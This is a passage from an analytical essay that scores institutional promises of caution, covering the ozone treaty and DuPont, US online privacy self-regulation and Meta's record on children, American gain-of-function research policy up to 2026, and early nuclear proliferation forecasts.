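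By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The atmosphere has responded slowly, as the chemistry implied. The amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The last complete scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment's main report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

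A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years, covering 27.1 million square kilometres at its peak. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. With the chlorine levels of 2000, the same weather would have produced a hole about 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

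Someone also broke the treaty. In 2018 scientists at NOAA reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had apparently gone back to using the gas to make foam. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the rise. Countries' reports under the treaty had not revealed the breach, and scientists found it only because they were independently measuring the air. It is therefore worrying that governments failed to agree in November 2026 on how to run extra monitoring stations in regions that have few.

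A less noticed failure came from the treaty's assumptions. Negotiators exempted substances that factories use up as ingredients for other chemicals, expecting only 0.5 percent to leak and the use to decline. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) describes a study that found this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 percent now leaks. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

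Governments' 1987 promise to halve CFC production still held up better than most. They went on to end almost all production, and the one large known breach ended after several years. The promise counts as "held in part" only because the treaty came late, 13 years after the first warning and two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer.

### Why governments and companies agreed

The existence of substitutes, a popular explanation for the CFC phase-out, does not account for its timing. DuPont had identified candidates by the late 1970s but shelved them because nobody would pay more while CFCs were legal. The prospect of regulation created a market for them. The substitutes made the phase-out affordable, and without them the treaty would probably have been much weaker.

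The small number of producers is a weak explanation for a similar reason. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated the business in 1988, but the industry was at least as concentrated during the stall. Concentration also did not make the lead additive industry careful, although a single company sold most of America's supply for decades. It probably did help once DuPont had changed its mind, because there were few other firms to persuade and each could hope to earn more from the replacements.

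The discovery of the ozone hole fits the dates better. Negotiations had produced only a research treaty before then, but governments agreed to binding cuts two years later. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger rather than a scientific one, because its cause was still in dispute when governments signed. But the United States banned CFC aerosols without visible damage, and DuPont's 1986 internal assessment was based on growth in production.

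The trade measures do more to explain which countries joined the treaty than why it existed. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. The money for developing countries was another incentive to join. The effects of the two are hard to separate because most countries faced both.

American leadership mattered most through the threat of domestic regulation. The EPA was under legal pressure to act, so DuPont faced the possibility of rules that, like the aerosol ban, would bind it but not its European rivals. Regulation in one country would have sent customers to foreign producers of cheap CFCs, whereas a treaty would bind all the ‌producers. This answers an objection to Maxwell and Briscoe's account, that DuPont should have welcomed regulation in 1980 if substitutes promised higher profits. NRDC makes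 the same argument about competition, though it is describing the effects of its own lawsuit.

The threat of regulation existed when the EPA proposed its rules in 1980, but it led to nothing until the ozone hole made further delay hard to defend. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that politics, science and profit were all necessary. One case cannot establish that, but it shows that DuPont's pledge was never enough by itself, because the company supported cuts only when it also expected regulation and had something else to sell.

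## Internet privacy and social media, 1996 to 2026

In the late 1990s the American government tried to make internet companies careful by threatening regulation, a threat that had earlier helped persuade DuPont. The government would let the companies write their own rules and pass a law only if that failed.

The policy began with Section 230, part of a telecommunications act of February 1996. The year before, a New York court had ruled that an online service could be liable for its users' posts because it screened them, which gave companies a reason not to screen at all. Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, protects a website from being treated as the publisher of its users' posts and from being held liable for removing offensive material in good faith. It does not require screening, so it also protects sites that do none.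 Congress said it wanted to keep the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

In July 1997 the White House published a framework for electronic commerce that took the same approach to privacy. Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge, described it as a commitment by government not to act, according to the law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding (1997). The administration added that if industry could not protect privacy effectively, "we will reevaluate this policy", but it set no deadline and no measure of success.

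### A measure and a deadline

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, supplied both. It judged websites by four principles, which government agencies had been developing since 1973:

1. Notice: a site tells people what information it collects and how it uses it.
2. Choice: people can refuse further uses, such as marketing or sale to other companies.
3. Access: people can see what a site holds about them and correct it.
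4. Security: the site takes reasonable steps to protect the information.

In March 1998, forty FTC employees spent two weeks examining more than 1,400 websites. In June, the FTC reported that 92 percent of the 674 commercial sites in its general sample collected personal information, but only 14 percent disclosed anything about what they did with it. The agency was most concerned about children's sites. It found that 89 percent of the 212 sites in that group collected personal information from children, and fewer than 10 percent gave parents any control.

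In July 1998 the FTC's commissioners told a House subcommittee that they were still hopeful about self-regulation, but that the government would need new powers unless industry had effective, broad-based programmes "by the end of this year" (FTC testimony, 1998). The Online Privacy Alliance, a new coalition of companies and trade associations, responded the same day with an assurance on its members' behalf. Its adviser Christine Varney, a former FTC commissioner, said that independent third parties should check whether sites kept their privacy promises (InternetNews, *Privacy Alliance Responds to FTC Pressure*).

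For the next test, Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, ran two surveys in March 1999 with industry money. The FTC based its 1999 report on them, then ran its own survey again in early 2000.

| Survey | Sample | Any privacy disclosure | All four principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 1998 | 674 commercial sites | 14% | – |
| FTC, 1998 | 111 most popular sites | 71% | – |
| Culnan, 1999 | 361 sites from the 7,500 busiest | 66% | 10% |
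| Culnan, 1999 | 100 busiest sites | 93% | 22% |
| FTC, 2000 | 335 sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month | 88% | 20% |
| FTC, 2000 | 91 of the 100 busiest sites | 100% | 42% |

The 20 and 42 percent are shares of the sites that collected identifying information, which was nearly all of them.

Part of the one-year jump from 14 to 66 percent in the share of sites posting a privacy notice came from a difference in sampling. The FTC drew its 1998 sample from a list of more than 225,000 sites, while Culnan drew hers from the 7,500 busiest, which were more likely to post a notice. The rise among the most popular sites, from 71 to 93 percent, is a better measure of the trend.

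By July 1999 the deadline was seven months past, and only a tenth of the sites in Culnan's larger sample touched on all four principles. The FTC still decided, by three votes to one, that legislation was "not appropriate at this time". *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), the agency's report to Congress, describes real progress in giving notice, as well as promising schemes that let approved sites display a privacy seal. The largest scheme, TRUSTe, had just over 500 members. American Banker reported that the FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, gave the industry a B+ and Representative Edward Markey gave it "a big fat F".

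The commissioners disagreed about how much time to allow. Sheila Anthony dissented in part, because she thought it might be time for minimum federal standards (FTC, 1999). Orson Swindle voted with the majority but thought the report too gloomy. He wrote in his *Separate Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* that the agency had spelled out the four principles in detail only a year before, so it was early to blame companies for not meeting all of them. He also warned the industry that there were "many eager and willing to regulate" if it failed to make progress.

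### The reversal of May 2000

Ten months later the FTC asked Congress for a law. Pitofsky and Mozelle Thompson, who had both voted to wait in 1999, joined Anthony in a three-to-two majority. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) concluded that industry efforts alone "have not been sufficient". Only 41 percent of the larger sample met even the agency's standards for notice and choice, and only 8 percent displayed a privacy seal.

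Swindle called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* that the majority compared its 20 percent with Culnan's 10 percent, although the two surveys scored sites differently. Culnan gave a site credit for a principle if it mentioned any one element of it, whereas the FTC in 2000 required several elements for notice and choice. Under a method close to Culnan's, the FTC's figures would have been 25 percent of the larger sample and 57 percent of the busiest sites. The majority disclosed this in its endnotes.

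Swindle was right about the comparison. The rise from 10 to 25 percent is far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size, although the two samples came from different lists of sites. Self-regulation was improving faster than the majority's headline suggested.

But the FTC's scoring was also generous in places. A site earned credit for security if it said it took steps to protect information, and for access if it let people review, correct or delete some of their data, even if it offered only one of these options. The stricter standard for access in the agency's 1998 report would have cut the 20 percent to 11 percent. None of the surveys checked whether sites did what their notices promised, so all these figures measure only the caution that sites claimed.

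Swindle's other objections were about whether a law was wise. He wrote that the majority had not weighed its costs, and that small companies were already closing services for children because of the expense of a new children's privacy law. He also pointed out that self-regulation never covers every firm in an industry. That is true, but only a fifth of busy sites addressed all four principles, so the gap was much larger than a few holdouts.

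Thomas Leary, the other commissioner outside the majority, took a middle position in his statement on *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000). He wanted a law that required clear notice, both online and in ordinary shops, and would have left most of the rest to customers. He thought the survey measured what companies posted and gave little evidence of what customers wanted. He argued for notice because a loss of privacy is hard to undo. Someone who regrets buying a product usually loses only its price, but personal information that has spread cannot be made private again.

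The industry's assurance proved partly right. Companies did adopt privacy notices, but most did so after they had started collecting information, and the notices described much less protection than the four principles called for. The FTC also partly kept its own conditional commitment, asking for new powers about 17 months after its deadline.

### What Congress did

Congress acted quickly to protect children's privacy, passing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in October 1998, four months after the FTC published its first report. The act required sites to get a parent's consent before collecting information from a child under 13. The White House had warned in 1997 that the government might have to act if industry did not protect children, and this part of its policy held up.

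Congress passed no general privacy law for everyone else. Senator Ernest Hollings introduced a bill based largely on the FTC's recommendations (FindLaw, *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*), but it did not become law. In October 2001 the agency's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was "too soon" to conclude that anyone could write workable legislation. Instead, he promised to enforce existing laws and increase the resources for protecting privacy by half (FTC, 2001). The same day, Commissioner Sheila Anthony wrote that the private sector as a whole "continues to fail to effectively self regulate" (*Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda*, 2001).

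A quarter of a century later, the United States still had no nationwide consumer privacy framework. In June 2026 a House subcommittee debated the SECURE Data Act, which would create the first one. By then 22 states had passed their own privacy laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Experts told Quinlan, for *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026), that Congress would probably not pass a federal law that year. Swindle's warning to the industry was therefore wrong about Washington, where people were eager to regulate but did not manage to.

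Without a general privacy law, the FTC relied mainly on its power to punish deception. It could act against a company that broke its own privacy policy, but it could not make the company adopt one. A company that promised a lot, as Facebook did, therefore ran more legal risk if it fell short than a company that promised little. The same is true of voluntary commitments by AI companies.

### Facebook's promises

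In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of use, and many users took the new wording as a claim to own their posts forever. After protests, its founder Mark Zuckerberg restored the old terms and promised users a vote on future changes. A vote would bind the company only if at least 30 percent of active users, then about 60 million people, took part.

No vote came close to the turnout threshold that would have bound Facebook. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and nearly nine in ten opposed the company's proposals, one of which was to abolish voting. Facebook had about a billion users by then, so turnout was below 0.1 percent and the company went ahead. The promise held in part, because Facebook kept to its wording, but the arrangement lasted less than four years and the threshold made it almost impossible for users to block a change.

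In December 2009 Facebook made some user information public, including lists of friends that users had chosen to hide. The FTC charged it with deceiving its users, and the company settled in November 2011. It agreed to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and to accept outside privacy audits for 20 years. Zuckerberg admitted to "a bunch of mistakes" and said he was committed to making Facebook a leader in giving people control over their privacy.

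For several years afterwards, though, an app on Facebook could still collect information about its users' friends, even if they had never installed it. The maker of one personality quiz gave Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, data about as many as 87 million people. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the settlement. Zuckerberg's 2011 assurance did not hold up. The FTC could impose the fine because the promise had become a legal order, unlike anything in Facebook's blog posts.

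Zuckerberg testified to Congress about the scandal in April 2018. He said Facebook had not taken a broad enough view of its responsibility and would have more than 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of the year. Facebook reported that the number reached 30,000, so this assurance held, but it covered only staffing for that year. In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech.

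At the same hearings, Senator Ben Sasse asked whether social media companies hired consultants to work out how to stop people leaving. Zuckerberg replied that Facebook did not set up its product teams that way. In February 2026, lawyers in Los Angeles showed a jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he set goals for increasing the time people spent on the company's apps. Zuckerberg told the court that the company had since dropped such goals. The emails are too old to prove that his 2018 answer was false, but they show that the company had explicitly aimed to increase time spent a few years earlier.

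### Children on Instagram

Instagram, which Meta has owned since 2012, did not allow children under 13 to join, but the rule failed to keep them off the service for most of the 2010s. Jurors in Los Angeles saw an internal estimate from 2015 that about four million children under 13 were using it. Instagram did not start asking new users for their date of birth until December 2019.

A second example concerns strangers contacting teenagers. Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 that teenagers' accounts be private by default, according to a filing by school districts and other plaintiffs that became public in November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that Meta delayed the change after its growth team estimated how many teenage users the company would lose. Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private in 2021 and began extending the setting to existing teenage accounts in September 2024, almost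 14 years after the app's launch. Meta says the plaintiffs quoted selectively, but the dates of the changes are public.

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. On 24 March, a Santa Fe jury in a case brought by New Mexico's attorney general found that the company had misled the public about how safe its services were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their services since childhood, and awarded her $6 million, including punitive damages. The companies said they would appeal. Meta faced another jury in October, alongside Snap, the owner of Snapchat, over alleged harm to teenagers, according to Euronews' *Social media on trial again* (2026).

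Even if the appeals succeed, the assessment of how cautious Meta was need not change, because it depends on facts such as when Instagram began asking for people's ages. A court might decide that Section 230 or the right to free speech protects the company, or that the plaintiff's problems had other causes, without disputing those facts.

### How much harm?

Researchers disagree about how much social media harms young people. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in depression among teenagers, especially girls, since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers replies that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that unhappy teenagers may use social media more.

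The statistics partly support both sides. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. But an average can hide serious harm to a minority, and the study measured the use of all screens, not just social media. In an experiment before the 2018 American elections, economists paid adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and leaving made them slightly happier. According to the plaintiffs' filing, Meta found in 2020 that people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness, and the company then ended the project. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, since participants may have expected to feel better.

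Such experiments cannot settle Haidt's main claim, which is about the effects of a whole generation moving its social life online. A teenager who quits alone may lose touch with friends who stay, so the experiment could miss a benefit of everyone leaving together. It could also exaggerate the benefit if participants report what they think researchers want to hear.

The dispute does not change the verdicts on Meta's caution, but it matters for judging the age limits that governments have begun to impose.

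### Age limits

Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect on 10 December 2025. Large platforms must take reasonable steps to stop anyone younger from holding an account or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The law does not punish children or their parents. Denmark's government agreed on a minimum age of 15 in November 2025, and France's lower house voted for the same age in January 2026.

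In the first weeks of Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the government. They could therefore find many under-age users once a law required it. The number of children who stopped using social media may be smaller, because one child may have several accounts, and can open another with a false age or watch videos without logging in. By March 2026, Australia's online safety regulator was reporting that many children under 16 still had accounts.

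Researchers will need longer to establish whether the children who did leave are any happier. The rules changed nationwide on the same day, so there is no Australian control group, but researchers can compare children just below and just above 16, or Australia with countries that have no age limit.

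## Gain-of-function research, 2011 to today

The American government paid for much of the research that makes pathogens more dangerous, so it had more power over this research than over social media companies, which it left largely to regulate themselves. It cut off funding for the research twice, in 2014 and 2025.

The gain-of-function research that worries people alters a virus or other pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new species. Researchers do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and other defences, according to *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Critics fear that an altered pathogen will escape from a laboratory, or that published results will help someone to make a weapon. People who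 agree on what an experiment involves can still disagree about whether to do it, because they have to weigh a somewhat better chance of being ready for a pandemic against a small risk of starting one, and nobody can measure either very well.

### The sixty-day pause

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between mammals. In nature H5N1 hardly ever passes from person to person, but it had killed 59 percent of the 610 people with confirmed infections since 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, urged the journals Science and Nature to leave key parts out of the teams' papers.

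On 20 January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in gain-of-function work so that governments and scientists could discuss it. The pause lasted a year. On 23 January 2013, forty of the researchers declared it over, but only for countries that had settled their safety rules. The United States had not, so Kawaoka had to keep waiting, while Fouchier could restart his Dutch-funded work.

The flu researchers kept their promise to pause. Their moratorium began before any known accident and lasted six times as long as they had announced. They gave up less than Paul Berg did in the 1970s, though, because they had already made their viruses, while Berg gave up an experiment he had not yet done. The pause also did not keep the results secret. The NSABB reversed its advice in March 2012, with 6 of its 18 voting members still opposed to publishing some details of Fouchier's study, and the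 journals printed both papers in full within three months.

It is less clear that the researchers used the time well. They decided for themselves that they had met the moratorium's aims, much as DuPont decided for itself when the evidence against CFCs was good enough. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" in CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. Nature's editors also regretted this, although they thought the year had brought closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits. Michael Osterholm, an NSABB member who directs CIDRAP, trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to work safely but worried that less careful laboratories might copy them.

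Meanwhile, in March 2012, the American government told its agencies to review research that makes certain pathogens more lethal or transmissible. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) noted that an agency could classify such research or stop funding it if milder measures were not enough. When the moratorium ended, Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH had funded both teams, said he expected the American funding rules for H5N1 within several weeks rather than several months. He was right. The government released new policies on 21 February, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The new requirements covered H5N1 and 14 other agents but did not satisfy some advocates of tougher oversight, according to Malakoff and Enserink (2013) in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*.

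### Three projects in five years

In October 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses until it had a new policy. The NIH lifted the pause more than three years later, in December 2017, when the policy was ready, so this pause also ended on its stated terms. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) says that the NIH kept funding such work on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan, China, so the pause may have stopped less research than it seemed to.

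The new policy was a review framework at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department. It worked in three steps:

1. The agency that was considering a grant decided whether the project was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent.
2. If so, the agency referred the project to a panel at HHS.
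3. The panel weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation, which the agency did not have to follow.

The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported an assurance that grants for making viruses more dangerous would get an extra review before the final funding decision.

A review system, unlike a pause, can be in force for years and examine or stop almost nothing, so its score has to depend on what it examined. By January 2023 the HHS panel had examined three proposals. The NIH had referred all of them, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

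Three may not be too few, since hardly anyone may have proposed such work, or scientists may have avoided it because they did not want the extra review. But a comment in NIH's *Written Public Comments* (2022) said that the funding agencies "fail to forward most proposals". An agency that wants to fund a project has little reason to send it to a slower and stricter committee, particularly if the agency can decide that the project doesn't qualify for review.

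Outsiders could not check which explanation was right. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that the policy was unclear about how HHS reviewed proposals and had gaps that might let risky research escape review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO recommended that HHS write down a standard for "reasonably anticipated" and tell the public who took part in the reviews and what expertise they had.

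The NSABB, which the government had asked to evaluate the framework, thought its definition was too narrow. The board warned in its draft report that focusing on pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent could lead agencies to overlook some research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. A virus that kills a small share of those it infects can still kill millions if it infects enough people.

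The "reasonably anticipated" standard also did not cover experiments with unexpected results. A Wuhan laboratory with an NIH subgrant made a SARS-like virus that grew far better than the original, and the experiment did not receive the proper oversight. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reports that the NIH explained this by saying the result had been unexpected. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group critical of the NIH, but the explanation is the agency's own.

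The 2017 assurance held only in part. Three proposals went through the extra review, but the assurance had covered all grants for making viruses more dangerous. It would be hard to show that the assurance failed completely without knowing how many proposals the panel should have seen.

### A policy that stopped a day early

The covid pandemic made the subject far more political. The origin of the virus, whether a laboratory or animals, is still disputed, but suspicion of a laboratory origin was enough to change policy. Congress ordered the GAO audit in its covid relief act of 2020, and concern about American-funded research in Wuhan helped bring about new rules in May 2024.

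The White House's 2024 rules merged the separate policies on gain-of-function research and "dual-use" research, whose results could help someone make a weapon. They required special review for more studies, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give the policy an A minus. It was clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not learn details of the risky projects. Funding agencies would also still decide which projects qualified for the tougher review.

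The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). Two days later the NIH withdrew its instructions for implementing the policy, although universities had already prepared for it. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health had publicised a commentary saying the policy "would establish strong oversight". As a forecast, this failed because the oversight never began, but the commentary was about the policy's text and may have been right about that.

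The order required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere at least until the new policy was ready. The NIH immediately refused new applications, announced suspensions of existing work in June, and named 40 projects in July.

Even people who wanted a ban disliked the list. According to Britschgi, many of the projects concerned bacteria or fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost none concerned viruses. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Science article. Some studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

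Ebright accused the NIH's virology staff of having "nullified the executive order" by not reporting their own projects. He said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the order's definition and should have been on the list. He was guessing at the staff's motives, and the NIH insisted that it strongly supported the order. A vague definition could have caused some of the same mistakes. Either way, the suspension shared a weakness with the 2017 framework because both reached only the projects that somebody at the agency chose to flag.

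The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor before the agency let him go that August, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for the delay. The arguments he had heard were about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July, almost 11 months after the deadline. The order's promise of a new policy was partly kept.

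### What the 2026 policy bans

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets out the new rules. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called them the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Earlier policies had paused such research or required agencies to review it.

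The ban applies to federal funding and covers projects that meet two conditions. First, the research must aim at, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The new policy covers any biological agent instead of relying on lists of pathogens as earlier policies did, which closes some loopholes but leaves more to judgement.

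Research that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes goes into a second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research. The government can fund it after a review by a single independent body, whose members' names will be public. The body's task is to make sure that a project stays out of the banned category, not to decide whether dangerous work is worth the risk. Researchers must submit a safety plan that shows how their project will stay out of that category. If an experiment produces a dangerous result anyway, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

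Bhattacharya wrote in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer be able to mark their own homework. This is mostly right about the review, although the review body only makes recommendations and the agency still decides what to fund. It is less accurate about choosing what to review, the step that went wrong before. Researchers first judge their own projects, their universities certify that judgement, and the agencies are supposed to catch what both have missed. But the new policy adds a check that the 2017 framework lacked. The review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no concern, and a university can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years over a false one.

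A footnote extends the ban on federal funding to the creation of mirror organisms. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, and natural life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror organism would be a microbe built from the opposite forms. No one is known to have made one, but in theory it could threaten all life on Earth. No government has outlawed the research, and Huxiu reports that some scientists think a ban is premature. The footnote is still an unusually early form of caution, since most rules on pathogens came after someone had done the experiment that alarmed people.

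### Private money and computer models

The funding ban does not stop anyone from doing dangerous research with private money. A university that takes federal life sciences money must report such work to its main funding agency once a year. The government only "strongly" encourages institutions that take no federal money to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that those that don't may later lose eligibility for grants and contracts. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. The 2025 order had called for a strategy on research without federal funding, and 14 months later the government was still promising a working group to explore one.

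The NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines didn't bind private companies in the 1970s either, but companies apparently followed them anyway. This is only mildly reassuring for gain-of-function research, because a single firm or foreign laboratory that ignored the rules could cause a pandemic.

Purely computational research is also exempt, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the agent. A White House group will monitor research that combines biology with AI. Because of the exemption, much of the protection has to come from controlling physical materials. In June 2026 technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked lawmakers to require screening of online orders for synthetic DNA, according to Nextgov's *White House's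 new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. They warned that AI might make it easier to get the knowledge needed for biological weapons. In November the NIH told the researchers it funds that, starting in July 2027, they must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy.

### Objections and replies

The American Society for Microbiology argued that the policy's categories are so broad that they will weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer buildings and better training. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to frighten scientists away from all infectious disease research.

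Bhattacharya had answered the main point when Trump signed the order in 2025, saying that this research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one. The policy itself is milder. It does not prohibit the development of vaccines, drugs and other medical defences, it requires reviewers to weigh such benefits against the possible harm, and it allows a review within 30 days in an emergency or for national security. These provisions answer only part of the objection, because they help a vaccine project that somebody submits but not one that a university drops for fear of losing five years of funding.

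Gronvall also objects that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The policy addresses this by counting a result as a potential outcome only if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes disasters that are merely conceivable. But experts will disagree about what is trivial. Unpredictability also supports the case against the research, since the Wuhan experiment escaped review because nobody had expected its result.

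Lipsitch's complaint is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because he wanted tighter rules. He said that the ways agencies might carry out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The list of 40 projects was too restrictive in stopping work on a treatable disease and, if Ebright is right, too permissive in letting dozens of riskier virus projects continue.

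Another GAO audit, in 2026, found that HHS agencies did not routinely publish key details about the risks of their pathogen research or how they reduced those risks. According to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*, HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation to publish more, but said it would work on transparency. The new review body must report on its recommendations every year, which should make its reviews easier to count than those under the 2017 framework.

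### Waiting for the guidance

How the policy works will depend on instructions that each agency has to write. Counting from 20 July, one section of the policy gives agencies 180 days to write them (until 16 January 2027), and another gives 120 days (until 17 November 2026). The review body was due within 90 days, in October.

In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still listed the NIH's guidance as something to watch for. The newest entry dates from 16 November, a day before the shorter deadline, so the list does not show that the NIH missed that deadline. It is also unclear whether the review body exists yet. It is therefore too early to judge the 2026 policy.

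NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that the 40 projects on the agency's list remain paused until NIH has its own requirements in place. The 2025 order had tied the suspension to a policy due in four months, but by December 2026 the projects had been paused for about 17 months.

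## Forecasts that nobody would hold back

When a prediction of caution fails, institutions may have been reckless, or people may simply be bad at predicting what institutions will do. To find out which, we also need to score forecasts that nobody would hold back. Lord Fisher correctly predicted that Germany would use its submarines against merchant ships, but the many people who expected mass gas attacks in Europe in the Second World War were wrong. People made many more such forecasts about nuclear weapons, nuclear power, and the cloning and editing of human embryos.

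A failed forecast of recklessness is evidence of caution only if fear of harm was part of the reason.

### The arms race

In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, a committee of Chicago scientists led by the physicist James Franck wrote to the American government. They warned that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb.

The United States made one serious attempt to prevent the nuclear arms race. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing it at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. The authority could inspect any country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the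 bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

The Franck committee's forecast held. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Andrei Gromyko, who had rejected the plan on the Soviet Union's behalf, wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. When the Cold War ended, the two countries had some 57,000 nuclear weapons between them.

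### Fifteen or twenty or twenty-five

Forecasts of how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons were much less accurate. In a 1960 election debate, John F. Kennedy cited "indications" that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). The actual number by then was five.

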